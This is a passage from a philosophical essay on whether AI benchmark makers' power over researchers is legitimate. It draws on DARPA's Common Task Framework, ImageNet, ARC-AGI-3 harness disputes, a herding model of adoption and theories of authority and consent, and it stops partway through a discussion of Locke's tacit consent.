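# The Legitimacy of AI Benchmarks' Power: Voluntary Adoption as a Source of Authority and Its Limits

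## What power does a benchmark have, and why would it need to be legitimate?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI systems. It is one kind of evaluation, the wider term for any organised test of an AI system. A university group, company or nonprofit writes and publishes a benchmark, and others decide whether to use it. No law requires anyone to use most benchmarks. Once a benchmark is widely used, researchers judge progress in their field by its scores, and the company with the top score can advertise the best model. Regulators have begun to look at these scores too.

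In *Evaluation for Change*, Bommasani (2022) argued that an evaluation gets its power from adoption, and that this power is legitimate, at least at first, because early adopters choose the evaluation freely. He also recognized the worry of value imposition, in which a handful of researchers build the test and a whole field ends up working toward what those researchers thought important. Whether free adoption can answer that worry depends on what the power consists of and on what "legitimate" means.

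### A small example

MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is one of the simplest benchmarks. The model sees a small grey image and has to say which digit, from 0 to 9, it shows. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, use MNIST to identify the four parts of a typical benchmark: a problem, a dataset, a metric and a public leaderboard. The problem is to name the digit, and the dataset is split into images for training the model and images that the testers hold back. The metric is accuracy, the share of held-back images that the model labels correctly, and the leaderboard ranks models by score. Current methods reach about 99.87%, or roughly 13 mistakes in 10,000 images, and researchers regard the problem as solved. Newer benchmarks often include many problems and several metrics, so somebody also has to decide how to combine the scores.

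### What the maker decides

A benchmark's maker, the person or body that designs and maintains it, chooses the tasks, and that choice can determine which model ranks first. Oh (2026), in *Position*, compared pairs of top models on each of ten public leaderboards. Oh checked whether the model with the better average led by more than a trivial margin, won on more than 60% of the tasks, and would keep its lead without a fifth of the datasets. In more than half of the pairs, the leader failed at least one of these checks. Some of those leads would have disappeared if the maker had chosen slightly different tasks.

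The choice of what to test also determines whose work appears at all. Branford and Kraft (2026) point out in *The Benchmark Trap* that most popular benchmarks for language models test only English. A group that builds good systems for a language with little written material online may have nothing to enter in a prominent ranking.

A benchmark's metric also determines how much each kind of error counts. Suppose a benchmark contains 1,000 medical scans, ten of which show a rare disease. A model that answers "healthy" every time gets 99% accuracy but misses every sick patient. On recall, the share of real cases a model finds, it scores zero. Branford and Kraft stress that choosing between accuracy and recall is a judgement about which mistakes matter.

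Benchmark makers also decide who may enter and under what conditions. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI series of puzzle benchmarks, publishes its rules in unusual detail. For its verified leaderboard, it selects models at its own discretion, requires commercial providers to have more than $10 million in monthly revenue, runs each test once, and gives models no extra tools, such as code execution, unless it says otherwise. It can permanently bar anyone who cheats. It also caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but it seems to have waived this limit for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, since every ARC-AGI-3 run it reported for that model cost more. Developers who do not qualify can post scores on a separate community leaderboard, which ARC Prize does not normally verify.

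The harness, the software that governs what a model remembers and which tools it can reach, may be the least visible of these conditions. In July 2026 OpenAI complained about the harness used for ARC-AGI-3, on which its GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and cut the oldest part of the game history when the record grew too long. OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products, and the score on the public puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize replied, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that using one standard setup without any provider's special settings keeps the comparison fair. When GPT-6 Astra came out, ARC Prize tested it both ways. ARC Prize's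 *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own memory features.

Finally, the maker decides when a test has run its course. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model the power of a single test item to tell models apart as

$$d = \phi(\theta - c)\,(1 - z),$$

where $\theta$ is the item's difficulty, $c$ is the ability of the best current models, and $z$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the item has leaked into training data or developers have tuned their systems to it. The function $\phi$ peaks when difficulty and ability match. An item that every model solves separates nobody, and neither does an item that every model fails. So a fixed test wears out as models improve, and somebody has to choose its successor. ARC Prize brings out a new version roughly once a year. By November 2026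 ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% on ARC-AGI-3. The organisation had already said it was exploring how a future test might measure open-ended innovation, or an AI's ability to improve itself. That is a large thing for a small nonprofit to be deciding.

### How the choices reach researchers

These decisions can affect even a researcher who never looks at a leaderboard, mostly through peer review. The organisers of ACL 2021, a leading conference on language technology, told reviewers not to reject a paper merely because its results fell short of the state of the art (the best score so far). ACL 2021's *Reviewing Advice* explains that some reviewers at earlier conferences had given low scores to any system that missed that mark. Oh found that the share of abstracts mentioning "state-of-the-art" at major AI conferences between 2021 and 2025 often passed 30%. That share probably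 overstates how many papers claimed to beat the record, since not every mention is such a claim, but it does show what authors think reviewers want to read.

In the late 1980s DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, had to judge whether the AI projects it funded were making progress, after years of largely unfulfilled promises. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, it responded with the Common Task Framework, which combined a concrete problem, public data for building a solution, and a score on data that the contestants had not seen. DARPA had the money to make this the norm. Modern benchmarking therefore did not begin purely as a free choice by researchers, which is a problem for any account that bases its legitimacy on free choice alone.

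Some benchmark makers offer prize money. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) announced a first award of $37,500 for open-source entries and gave "create incentives" as one of its purposes. Companies also have their own reasons to compete, and some benchmarks suit them. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of the critical literature, notes that current benchmark tasks tend to need a lot of data, which favours models from industry. Industry's share of the biggest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021.

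There is less evidence about hiring and promotion. Branford and Kraft write that a researcher who refuses to compete on benchmarks is likely to suffer significant professional harm, and that colleagues may not recognize the alternative work as an achievement. This is plausible, given what reviewers have done and how much academic careers depend on publication, but they argue for it without counting how many jobs researchers have lost this way.

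The press brings benchmark scores to their widest audience, usually without the conditions under which they were measured, and a benchmark's maker may be unable to prevent this even by publishing every caveat. OpenAI declared the AGI era (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across the board) based on GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* then explained to a general audience that the same model scored 62.7% on the benchmark's own software. ARC Prize, the benchmark's maker, had published both scores on launch day and had said explicitly that it was not calling the model AGI.

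The pressure is also uneven. In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight early-career computer scientists about leaderboards for language models. Those who work on language processing felt they had to compare their systems with the state of the art, while those who study human–computer interaction, or computer systems and privacy, reported no such pressure. The sample was small and recruited largely through one Canadian university, so it can't show how common either experience is. Still, the split makes sense, because the pressure falls on people whose papers reviewers will judge by benchmark results.

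### Steering on purpose

Well-meaning dataset builders sometimes gain this power by accident, but makers know that benchmarks steer people, and some recommend them for that reason. The clearest statement is the Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, practical advice by its director, Dan Hendrycks, who helped create MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects that became a standard test of language models. It argues that metrics drive machine learning, so "if we want to influence the field" we must define the metrics ourselves.

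Most of the advice that follows is about getting people to use the benchmark. According to this advice, designers should report a single number, even if the parts of the test are quite different in kind, because researchers will not keep track of eight. They should use the metric the field already uses, and write clean code so that nobody gives up in the first hour. Current systems should score low, or researchers will assume there is nothing left to do. Designers should not update the test often, so that scores stay comparable over time (ARC Prize does the opposite, with yearly versions). The Center for AI Safety adds that these qualities multiply instead of adding up, so one bad defect can ruin an otherwise excellent benchmark, and that the most used benchmarks are the most likely to gain further users.

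This is not sinister. The same text tells makers to learn how a community works before trying to mobilise it, and a centre that worries about AI safety has an honest reason to want more people working on safety. But some of the advice makes a benchmark less informative so that more people will use it. For example, averaging unlike things into one number hides which of them a model is bad at. A maker who follows the advice is trying to change what other people work on, so it is fair to ask what gives the maker the right to do that.

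### Power, authority and legitimacy

Power here means the ability to change what others do, with or without the right to do so. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) says that Alice has power over Bob if she can get him to do things he would not otherwise do. She can do this by making his life better or worse, changing his options, or changing what he believes and wants. Makers of popular benchmarks have some power of each kind. A high rank brings citations and customers, an eligibility rule removes an option, and a published score changes beliefs about which model is good. Lazar also holds that only agents exercise power, though social structures strongly influence who has it. On that view, the benchmark's maker and the reviewers and funders who act on its scores have power, but the benchmark itself does not.

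Authority is more than power, because it gives others reason to follow a ruling or accept a verdict without rechecking it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes theoretical authorities, which give people reasons to believe something, from practical authorities, which give them reasons to do something. A doctor making a diagnosis is the first kind, and a legislature setting a speed limit is the second. A benchmark can involve either. If an engineer reads that one model beats another at mathematics and believes it without running a test, she treats the benchmark as a theoretical authority. If she has to report her own model's score before a conference will take her paper seriously, somebody is claiming practical authority over her.

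Researchers can feel bound to use a benchmark even when they doubt its results. The people Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed mostly distrusted leaderboard rankings, yet the language researchers among them still felt obliged to make comparisons and kept doing so. Evidence about how well a benchmark measures its subject therefore does not by itself settle whether anyone may require its use.

The account of legitimacy that best fits benchmarks was developed for institutions such as the World Trade Organization. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) calls an institution legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, where ruling means issuing rules and trying to secure compliance by attaching costs to non-compliance or benefits to compliance. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense, here called perceived legitimacy, if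 people widely believe that it has that right. Disputes over the WTO's legitimacy are usually about whether it has the right to rule, not about how many people believe it does. Likewise, a survey in which nine out of ten researchers approved of a benchmark would establish its perceived legitimacy, but not whether it is legitimate in the normative sense.

Buchanan and Keohane add the condition that people subject to the power must have content-independent reasons to comply, or at least not to interfere. Such reasons hold whatever one thinks of the particular rule. In their example, if I join a club and agree to follow its rules, I have a reason to follow the one about jackets at dinner even if I think it silly, because I agreed to the rules. A researcher who reports a benchmark score because she thinks the tasks are good has a reason that depends on content. If she entered a competition and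 accepted its terms, her reason is like the club member's. If she reports the score only because a reviewer will mark her down otherwise, her reason also holds whatever the tasks are like, but it is plain self-interest, and Buchanan and Keohane insist that legitimacy has to give people moral reasons. Much everyday compliance with benchmarks is probably self-interested in this way.

Their conception is also mild enough to suit a leaderboard. Philosophers who write about the state usually tie legitimacy to a duty to obey every law and a right to use force. Buchanan and Keohane drop both, since the bodies they have in mind rarely coerce anyone. (They go on to build a full standard, which includes minimal moral acceptability and comparative benefit.)

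### Is it anything more than influence?

A sceptic can accept all these definitions and still think the question of legitimacy doesn't apply to benchmarks, just as it doesn't apply to a popular textbook. The textbook's author decides what a generation of students learns first and which problems they practise on, but nobody asks her for a mandate, because teachers choose the book and can replace it when they stop liking it. Benchmarks can be replaced too, since anyone can publish a rival. Five of the eight researchers whom Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed had barely heard of language-model leaderboards, and seven chose their models mainly on the advice of peers. When OpenAI disliked the official setup of ARC-AGI-3, it ran the public puzzles under its own settings and published the result.

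Buchanan and Keohane give the sceptic another argument. They say that some rules raise no question of legitimacy. Once a country has settled which side of the road to drive on, nearly everyone does best by complying, and hardly anyone objects to the choice on principle. Shared benchmarks are partly like this, because it helps if everybody reports results on the same test, and up to a point it matters little which test that is. If benchmarks did nothing but coordinate, there would be no reason to ask what right their makers have to set them.

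The comparison with the textbook fails because researchers can be penalized for not using a benchmark. A student who learns from another book can still pass if the exam tests the subject rather than the book. A researcher who ignores the expected benchmark may get a low score from the reviewer, however good her work is. Anyone may publish a rival benchmark, but this does not help her much. As Branford and Kraft observe, a new benchmark becomes a standard only if it is visible and addresses what the community already cares about, and until then most researchers work on terms that others set. A closer parallel would be a textbook that an examination board has prescribed, in which case students do have a claim to know why the board chose it.

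Benchmarks differ from the rule of the road because people disagree, for reasons they can defend, about how benchmarks should be designed. Both involve penalties for going against them, but the choice between driving on the left and the right raises no question of justice. People do differ over whether English should stand in for language, or whether a fair test of a model lets it keep its notes. The disagreement is sharper over toxicity. A widely used toxicity benchmark relies on a single automated tool, Perspective API, for its scores, and Branford and Kraft report that whole research communities came to rely on that tool's standard for what counts as toxic, despite its known biases. There are several defensible places to draw that line, and whoever draws it takes a side. For Buchanan and Keohane, considerable moral disagreement about how to design an institution is what makes questions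 of legitimacy arise.

The reply works, but the analogy to the World Trade Organization is imperfect. That body both applies the rules and settles disputes under them, while in AI the work is usually divided. The makers of a dataset write the rules, and reviewers, funders and customers impose the penalties, often without asking the makers. It would be unfair to hold the builders of MNIST responsible for every reviewer who wanted a higher number. Some makers do enforce, as ARC Prize does with its prize money and its power to exclude, and a maker who follows the Center for AI Safety's advice is at least counting on others to adopt the metric. But when a maker has only published a test, the duty to explain falls mainly on those who turned a useful test into a requirement.

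Lazar thinks a good purpose is never quite enough to justify power, so showing that a benchmark is good would not settle whether its power is legitimate. When some people shape the choices of others, those others have an objection based on their freedom, their equality and their share in running their common affairs. Good results may outweigh that objection, but removing it requires that the right people hold the power, use it for the right ends and follow the right procedures. The objection is stronger the more deeply the power affects someone's life, the more of their choices it covers and the fewer people hold it. A leaderboard that three laboratories consult for convenience therefore needs hardly any justification, while one that determines whether a doctoral student can publish needs a good deal more.

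## How does early adoption give a benchmark authority?

Bommasani's argument depends on the people who used a benchmark before anyone expected them to. Their choice could support its authority in two ways. It may be evidence that the benchmark is good, since experts looked at it and thought it worth their time. It also gives researchers a common point of comparison, which is useful in itself. Whether choosing a benchmark also counts as consenting to its authority is a separate question. The strength of both kinds of support depends partly on why the early adopters used the benchmark, and their reasons differed in two of the best-known cases. American speech researchers in the 1980s used a shared test because their funder set one, while image researchers took up ImageNet voluntarily after 2009.

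### The common task method

In *AI as a Sport*, Orr and Kang (2024) credit DARPA's Common Task Framework to Charles Wayne, a manager at the agency, who used it in 1986 to restore funding the field had lost in the 1970s. A government standards body chose the test data. Hardly anyone liked the framework at first. Some officials doubted that measurement could rescue the technology, and researchers complained that it felt like being back in first grade.

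Speech recognition was an early and unusually well-documented case. BBN, a research company, wrote queries and commands with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, and Texas Instruments recorded people reading them. BBN reported its first results at a DARPA meeting in March 1987, and Carnegie Mellon University followed about a month later. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran the tests in spring 1988. By 1991, DARPA was funding ten groups to work on spoken language, according to Wayne's *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs*.

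The funder set the test, but the laboratories had considerable influence over it. In *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*, Pallett (1987) describes discussing drafts with five of them in the summer of 1986. He worked at the National Bureau of Standards, which ran the tests. In January 1987, representatives of three laboratories agreed with the bureau and DARPA's manager to use sets of 100 sentences instead of 1,200, partly because processing took so long. BBN got the test speakers it wanted, who had already recorded all 600 training sentences. Carnegie Mellon preferred sentences that a person could read aloud in under six seconds, so the bureau left out the longer ones when it wrote scripts for live speakers.

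The tests made results comparable, though not immediately. In March 1987 each laboratory could still use its own scoring software. Pallett's follow-up paper, *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures for the June 1988 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (1988), gives the example of "San Diego", which the official word list treated as one word but BBN's system produced as two. Two laboratories could therefore report different error rates just because they counted words differently. The bureau wrote a common scoring program, borrowing features from the laboratories' own tools, and distributed it for the next round in October.

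Researchers who had objected to the tests also began testing their own systems every hour, and Orr and Kang report that some laboratories joined without any DARPA funding. One was AT&T, whose "voluntary participation" Wayne singled out for thanks. According to a conference abstract published by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011), the tests were meant to guard against fraud but turned out to have the larger benefit of making it easier for newcomers to enter the field and for researchers to learn from one another.

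### ImageNet

No funder required anyone to use ImageNet. A group led by Fei-Fei Li published it in 2009. It contained millions of photographs that online workers had sorted into thousands of categories. An annual contest using ImageNet ran from 2010 until 2017, according to Hardt and Recht's *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). Entrants trained a system on about 1.2 million labelled photographs, then had it name the main object in photographs it had not seen, choosing from 1,000 categories. The system had five guesses per photograph.

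In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered AlexNet in the ImageNet image-recognition contest. AlexNet was a deep neural network, a program with many layers of adjustable connections that learns from examples. It missed 15.3% of the test photographs, while the runner-up missed 26.2%. Until then, deep learning had carried a good deal of stigma. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says sceptics began to change their minds only when they saw impressive scores on a test that most of the field knew well. He thinks that without such benchmarks, the change might have come many years later or not at all.

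*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) treats 2013 as the first year of the shift to deep learning. That year, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded a conference devoted to it, and older approaches such as support vector machines soon faded. According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Koch and Peterson attribute this partly to the benchmarks. Deep learning's benchmark scores improve reliably as researchers add data and computing power. Other methods have different strengths but do not improve in this way, so a field that judged work mainly by accuracy was likely to drop them.

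Datasets usually become benchmarks through an informal and changeable process, according to Orr and Kang, who draw on a history of ImageNet by Emily Denton and colleagues. A team picks some data because it is convenient or available, and its model does well. Other teams then have to use the same data to show that their own models are better. People later take the number of users as a sign that the community has checked the test, even if very few of those users examined the data carefully.

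### How much evidence is there in an adoption?

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) presents a simple economic model of this problem, which shows how a crowd of sensible people can end up knowing hardly more than its first two members.

Suppose a new benchmark is equally likely to be good or bad. Experts decide one after another whether to adopt it. Each examines it privately and forms an opinion that is right 70% of the time. Each can also see what the earlier experts did, but not what they thought. An expert who finds the evidence evenly balanced goes with her own opinion.

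The first expert adopts the test if she likes it. If the second dislikes it, his opinion and hers cancel out, so he goes with his own and declines. If he adopts, he must have liked it too. The chance that both experts like a good test is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. The chance that both like a bad one is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. After two adoptions, the probability that the test is good is therefore

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{two adoptions}) = \frac{0.49}{0.49 + 0.09} = \frac{0.49}{0.58} \approx 84\%.$$

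Now suppose that the third expert dislikes the test. Taking her own opinion into account, she gets

$$\frac{0.49 \times 0.3}{0.49 \times 0.3 + 0.09 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.147}{0.210} = 70\%.$$

This is still better than even, so she adopts a test that she privately thinks is bad. The fourth expert knows that she would have adopted it whatever she thought, so he learns nothing from her choice. He and everyone after him are in the same position she was in. The probability is therefore still 84% after the hundredth adoption, the same as after the second.

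Adoption is much stronger evidence that a test is good when experts judge it independently. If ten experts all adopted a test without seeing one another's choices, the odds that it was good would be (7/3)<sup>10</sup>, or about 4,800 to 1. When experts can see one another's choices, a bad test has about a 16% chance of becoming the standard, however many people are waiting to judge it.

The number of users matters less than how many of them chose the benchmark independently, and why. The ten groups DARPA funded are weak evidence that its speech tests were good, because their grants gave them another reason to take part. AT&T had no such grant, so its decision to join is probably stronger evidence than several of theirs, though it may also have wanted to be seen beside its competitors. Prize money weakens the evidence in the same way. Orr and Kang recount that in 2006 Netflix offered $1 million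 to anyone who could improve its film recommendations by 10% on a dataset it supplied. More than 50,000 people from 186 countries took part. Netflix paid the winners in 2009 but never used their system, because the extra accuracy did not seem worth the engineering effort. The turnout showed that people wanted the money and the data, which was hard to find elsewhere at the time, but not that the test measured what Netflix needed.

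Convenience also weakens the evidence. If early adopters chose a test mainly because it was easy to download, their choices would depend only slightly on its quality. Two adoptions would raise the probability that the test is good to only about 60% if the adopters' opinions were right 55% of the time instead of 70%. Something close to this happened with an early benchmark. In the early 1960s Bill Highleyman of Bell Labs collected 1,800 handwritten letters and digits on punch cards and posted copies to laboratories that asked for them. The laboratories used the collection because they had few alternatives, even though he had told them that it was an incomplete and temporary standard and that a proper one would need more thought.

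The model leaves out some reasons to treat adoption as evidence of a benchmark's quality. Researchers talk to one another, can read a test before using it, and learn from working with it. A laboratory that still finds a benchmark helpful after two years of use has evidence that the first adopters lacked. If it would have given up a useless test, its continued use is evidence for others too. On the other hand, the model assumes that the experts' opinions are independent. Two people who trained in the same laboratory are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement would justify less than 84% confidence. The figure is best read as an illustration of how quickly further adoption can stop adding evidence.

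### What a shared test does for its users

Adoption can also support a benchmark's authority without being evidence of anything. The philosopher Joseph Raz argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority's role is to serve the people under it, which he calls the service conception of authority. On this view, the usual way to justify an authority is to show that people will do better at acting on the reasons they already have if they follow its rulings than if they decide for themselves.

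Raz adds that such an authority should base its rulings on reasons that already apply to the people concerned, and that once it has ruled, the ruling replaces those reasons in their deliberations instead of being weighed alongside them. In his example, two people ask an arbitrator to settle a dispute. She ought to decide on the merits of the dispute, not on what would suit her. Once she has decided, they can't go on acting on their own views of the merits, because that would make asking her pointless.

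A doctoral student who has built a new image classifier already has reasons to find out whether it beats existing methods and to be able to convince other people if it does. If she tests it on her own photographs, she may unintentionally pick ones that suit her method, and nobody else will have results on them. A method's results on its developers' data and on shared data can differ greatly. Bledsoe and Browning had reported that their method recognized 78.4% of hand-printed characters. When Highleyman and a colleague repeated the method on Highleyman's shared collection, it recognized 19.6%. Both figures may have been reported honestly, but only the second helps anyone choose between this method and another. The student will probably serve her own aims better by using the test that others use.

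Raz's second claim fits as well. If a researcher decides after each poor result that ImageNet has too many breeds of dog and shouldn't count, she is back to trusting her own judgement and gains nothing from the shared test. Many of the sceptics of 2012 expected little from neural networks, but they had agreed that the contest was a fair way to compare methods, and they accepted its result over their own expectations.

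The benchmark's authority here depends on other people using it. If nobody else does, the student can't use it to compare her method with other people's, however well designed it is. So when other laboratories adopt it, they help to make possible the comparisons that justify her in following it. In the herding model, adoption could only be a sign of quality that the benchmark already had.

One kind of support can therefore grow without the other. The hundredth laboratory to adopt a benchmark may add no evidence that the test is good, but it adds another set of results to compare with. As adoption spreads, researchers can gain stronger reasons to use a benchmark without gaining any new reason to believe what they conclude from it. The two are easy to confuse because both seem to grow with the number of users.

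Raz's argument can justify only so much. Coordination gives researchers a reason to share a test, but another test might have served them just as well. This kind of authority also has to be shown separately for each person and each question. A vision researcher comparing classifiers may have good reason to follow ImageNet, while an engineer who needs a model that runs on little power has much less, because the contest did not score energy use. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* describes a study that compared medical benchmarks with the tasks for which clinicians said they wanted AI. Most of the benchmarks did not meet those needs, and the most urgent tasks had no benchmarks. Following tests like these would not help a clinician act better on her own reasons, even if every AI laboratory had adopted them.

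### Do the rankings hold up?

If benchmarks serve researchers well, a method that wins on one dataset should usually win on others. Moritz Hardt, who studies benchmarks at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, has made the best scientific case that this happens. He also says the usual complaints about benchmarks are all true, including narrow research, gaming, bias and the use of poorly paid workers to label data. He adds that benchmarks have broken the rules of statistics from the start. Instead of locking the test data away, as a careful statistician would, machine learning researchers put it on the internet, where anyone could repeatedly tune a model against it.

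Even so, the rankings have been surprisingly stable. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. When researchers later compared it with ImageNet, popular models ranked in largely the same order on both, and the order on ImageNet carried over well to many other datasets. The most demanding check used ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images. Its creators tried to make it as different from ImageNet as possible in everything but size. When they trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

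The scores themselves did not carry over. A model's accuracy on one dataset is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, even when the two are similar. Hardt concludes that the main contribution of benchmarks to science is rankings. Rankings are useful to the doctoral student, who mainly wants to know whether her method is better than the alternatives, but much less useful to a hospital that wants to know how often a system will be wrong about its patients.

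This evidence came long after ImageNet had become the standard. The researchers who entered the contest in 2010 could not have known that its rankings would hold up elsewhere, and Hardt says that the field got away with neglecting the theory "mostly by sheer luck". Their choice turned out well, but that doesn't mean they had good grounds for it. Someone who adopts a new benchmark today can't rely on ImageNet's record, particularly since the conditions that made that record possible have changed.

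Nobody outside a company now knows what its models have trained on, whereas in the ImageNet contest everyone started from the same training images. Language models learn from huge collections of web text, and some will have trained on far more material resembling the test than others, so a worse model may score higher. Hardt thinks giving every model the same extra training on the task before testing it would remedy this.

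Benchmarks that combine many tasks raise a harder problem, because turning several rankings into one is like counting votes, and no method of counting is perfect. Suppose a leaderboard gives a model one point for every rival it beats on each of three tasks. Model A beats model B on the first two tasks and loses on the third, so A leads by two points to one. Now add two weaker models that lose to both A and B on the first two tasks but finish between them on the third, behind B and ahead of A. A now has six points and B has seven, so B has overtaken A although neither model has changed. According to Hardt, popular multi-task benchmarks have this problem, and the more varied the tasks are, the more sensitive the ranking has to be to irrelevant changes.

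He regards the last problem as existential. As models overtake the people who mark their answers, researchers are running out of ways to test them. One response is to have models mark each other, but they favour their own answers. Statistical methods can partly correct this bias using a few human labels. But when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best of these methods reduces the human labelling needed by at most half.

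Oh is more pessimistic, and cites other researchers' findings that the choice of test set often affects which model looks superior more than anything about the method does. This is hard to reconcile with the results from ImageNot. But Hardt's best evidence comes from image classifiers trained on the same data to do a single task, and he does not expect the same stability from leaderboards that combine many tasks. The defence is therefore weaker for the benchmarks that matter most now than its most famous example suggests.

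### What the tests measure

A benchmark can produce a stable ranking without measuring the ability it is meant to measure. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* describes a system that seemed very good at spotting collapsed lungs in X-rays. Most of the X-rays that showed a collapsed lung also showed a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition, and the system had learned to look for the tube. When researchers removed those images from the training data, its performance fell by more than 20%. Many laboratories could have adopted a test based on such X-rays and ranked their models on it without noticing that the models were detecting the tube.

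The X-ray test had poor construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the quality that its makers say it measures. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general point as

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I,$$

where $M(F)$ is the scores of a set of models $F$, $I$ is the conclusion someone wants to draw, and $A$ is the assumptions needed to get there. Some conclusions need only modest assumptions. To predict how models will do on further images of the same kind, it is enough that the test images are a large random sample and that the models did not learn from them. To conclude that a field is making progress on image classification in general, one also has to assume that ImageNet resembles other classification problems and represents the task fairly. ImageNot supports the first of these assumptions. A conclusion about reasoning or harmlessness needs more still, beginning with an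 account of what those words mean.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from papers at leading conferences. The experts found that 78.2% of the benchmarks defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave any evidence that the test measured what it was supposed to. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

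Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when they compared results, which is perhaps the hardest figure to excuse. Suppose one model gets 82% on a benchmark of 500 questions and another gets 80%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the margin of error on the difference is about plus or minus five percentage points, so the lead may well be chance. Readers who aren't told this may wrongly conclude that the first model is better.

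In the review by Bean and colleagues, a second expert reviewed a random sample of 46 papers, and agreement between the two experts was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. A contested definition is also not always a fault, since people disagree about what counts as harmless and no benchmark maker can settle that for them. A larger limitation is that the review covered published benchmarks, and another survey, of 3,765 benchmarks, found that only a small minority came into wide use. Adopters may have chosen the better ones, but the review did not check whether they had.

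The results suggest that even odds were a generous starting assumption for the herding model. If only 40% of new benchmarks were good, two adoptions by experts who are right 70% of the time would raise the probability to 78% instead of 84%. The third expert would still follow the first two, whatever their own judgment, so later adoptions would add no evidence that the benchmark is good.

Hardt's defence partly survives this criticism. ImageNet could rank classifiers usefully without a philosophical account of what recognizing a dog means, because researchers could check the rankings against other collections of labelled photographs. Harmlessness rankings are much harder to check this way. If two tests rank models differently, and their makers mean different things by "harmlessness", there may be no further fact that shows which ranking is right. Benchmarks therefore most need good definitions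 when their results are hardest to check in any other way.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* reports that most influential benchmarks first appeared as preprints, papers put online without peer review. Reviewers therefore had no chance to catch such problems before the benchmarks were released. The paper also discusses what critics call "peer-washing", where people accept frequent use and citation in place of scrutiny and keep using a dataset even after others have shown that it is flawed. Wide use does not show that each adopter judged the dataset independently, since later adopters may have followed earlier ones.

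The lack of peer review is probably less damaging than it sounds. Reviewers had accepted all of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues examined, which came from conference proceedings, yet five in six had no statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. Peer review would help more if reviewers asked for what later users need, such as scripts for reproducing the results. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* cites a separate study of 24 leading language-model benchmarks, only four of which came with such scripts. Without them, laboratories can end up running nominally the same test in different ways, as BBN and Carnegie Mellon did in early 1987.

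Published criticism can have a large effect even when it comes late. In the herding model, suppose that a hundred experts have adopted a test, and then an unfavourable audit appears that is no more reliable than any one expert's opinion. The probability that the test is good falls from 84% to 70%. The next expert who privately dislikes it now puts the chance at 50%, so she goes by her own opinion and declines. Her choice again reveals her opinion, so people after her can learn from it. She may still find it hard to do without the test, though, if everyone she wants to compare her work with uses it.

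## Is choosing to use a benchmark a form of consent to its authority?

A benchmark can be well made and useful to share without its maker having a right to anything. Consent could supply that right. When a patient agrees to an operation, the surgeon may do something that would otherwise be an assault. Another surgeon who is just as skilled may not, because the patient did not agree to him. If adopting a benchmark works in the same way, its users have given the maker permission to exercise power over them. The argument would run as follows:

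1. Nobody has to use the benchmark.
2. The people who use it chose to do so.
3. Anyone who chooses to submit to a rule gives its maker a right to apply it to them.
4. So the maker's power is legitimate.

This is a natural way to defend Bommasani's view of early adopters, and it does not depend on whether they chose well or whether anyone joined them.

The first premise is true of most benchmarks if "has to" means a legal duty. It was less true of the laboratories that took DARPA's money. David Singh Grewal, a political theorist who studies shared standards, also argues that a choice is hardly free when the alternatives have no other users. The second premise is true of almost everyone who reports a score in a paper, at least in the sense that they could have left it out.

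The third premise is harder to apply. Someone who uses a tape measure does not submit to its manufacturer, and people who use a benchmark may likewise be choosing a tool without submitting to its maker. The conclusion also goes further than the premises, which at most support power over the people who chose the benchmark, under the rules they chose.

### Locke's traveller and Hume's passenger

Philosophers have mostly debated this question about governments. John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1690) holds that only a person's own consent can make him subject to a government. Few people declare such consent, so Locke also recognized a tacit kind. In his view, anyone who uses a government's territory tacitly agrees to obey its laws, whether he owns land there, takes a lodging for a week or is "barely travelling freely on the highway". This tacit consent binds him only while the use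 lasts, so a landowner who sells his land is free to go elsewhere, whereas express consent makes someone a permanent member of the society.

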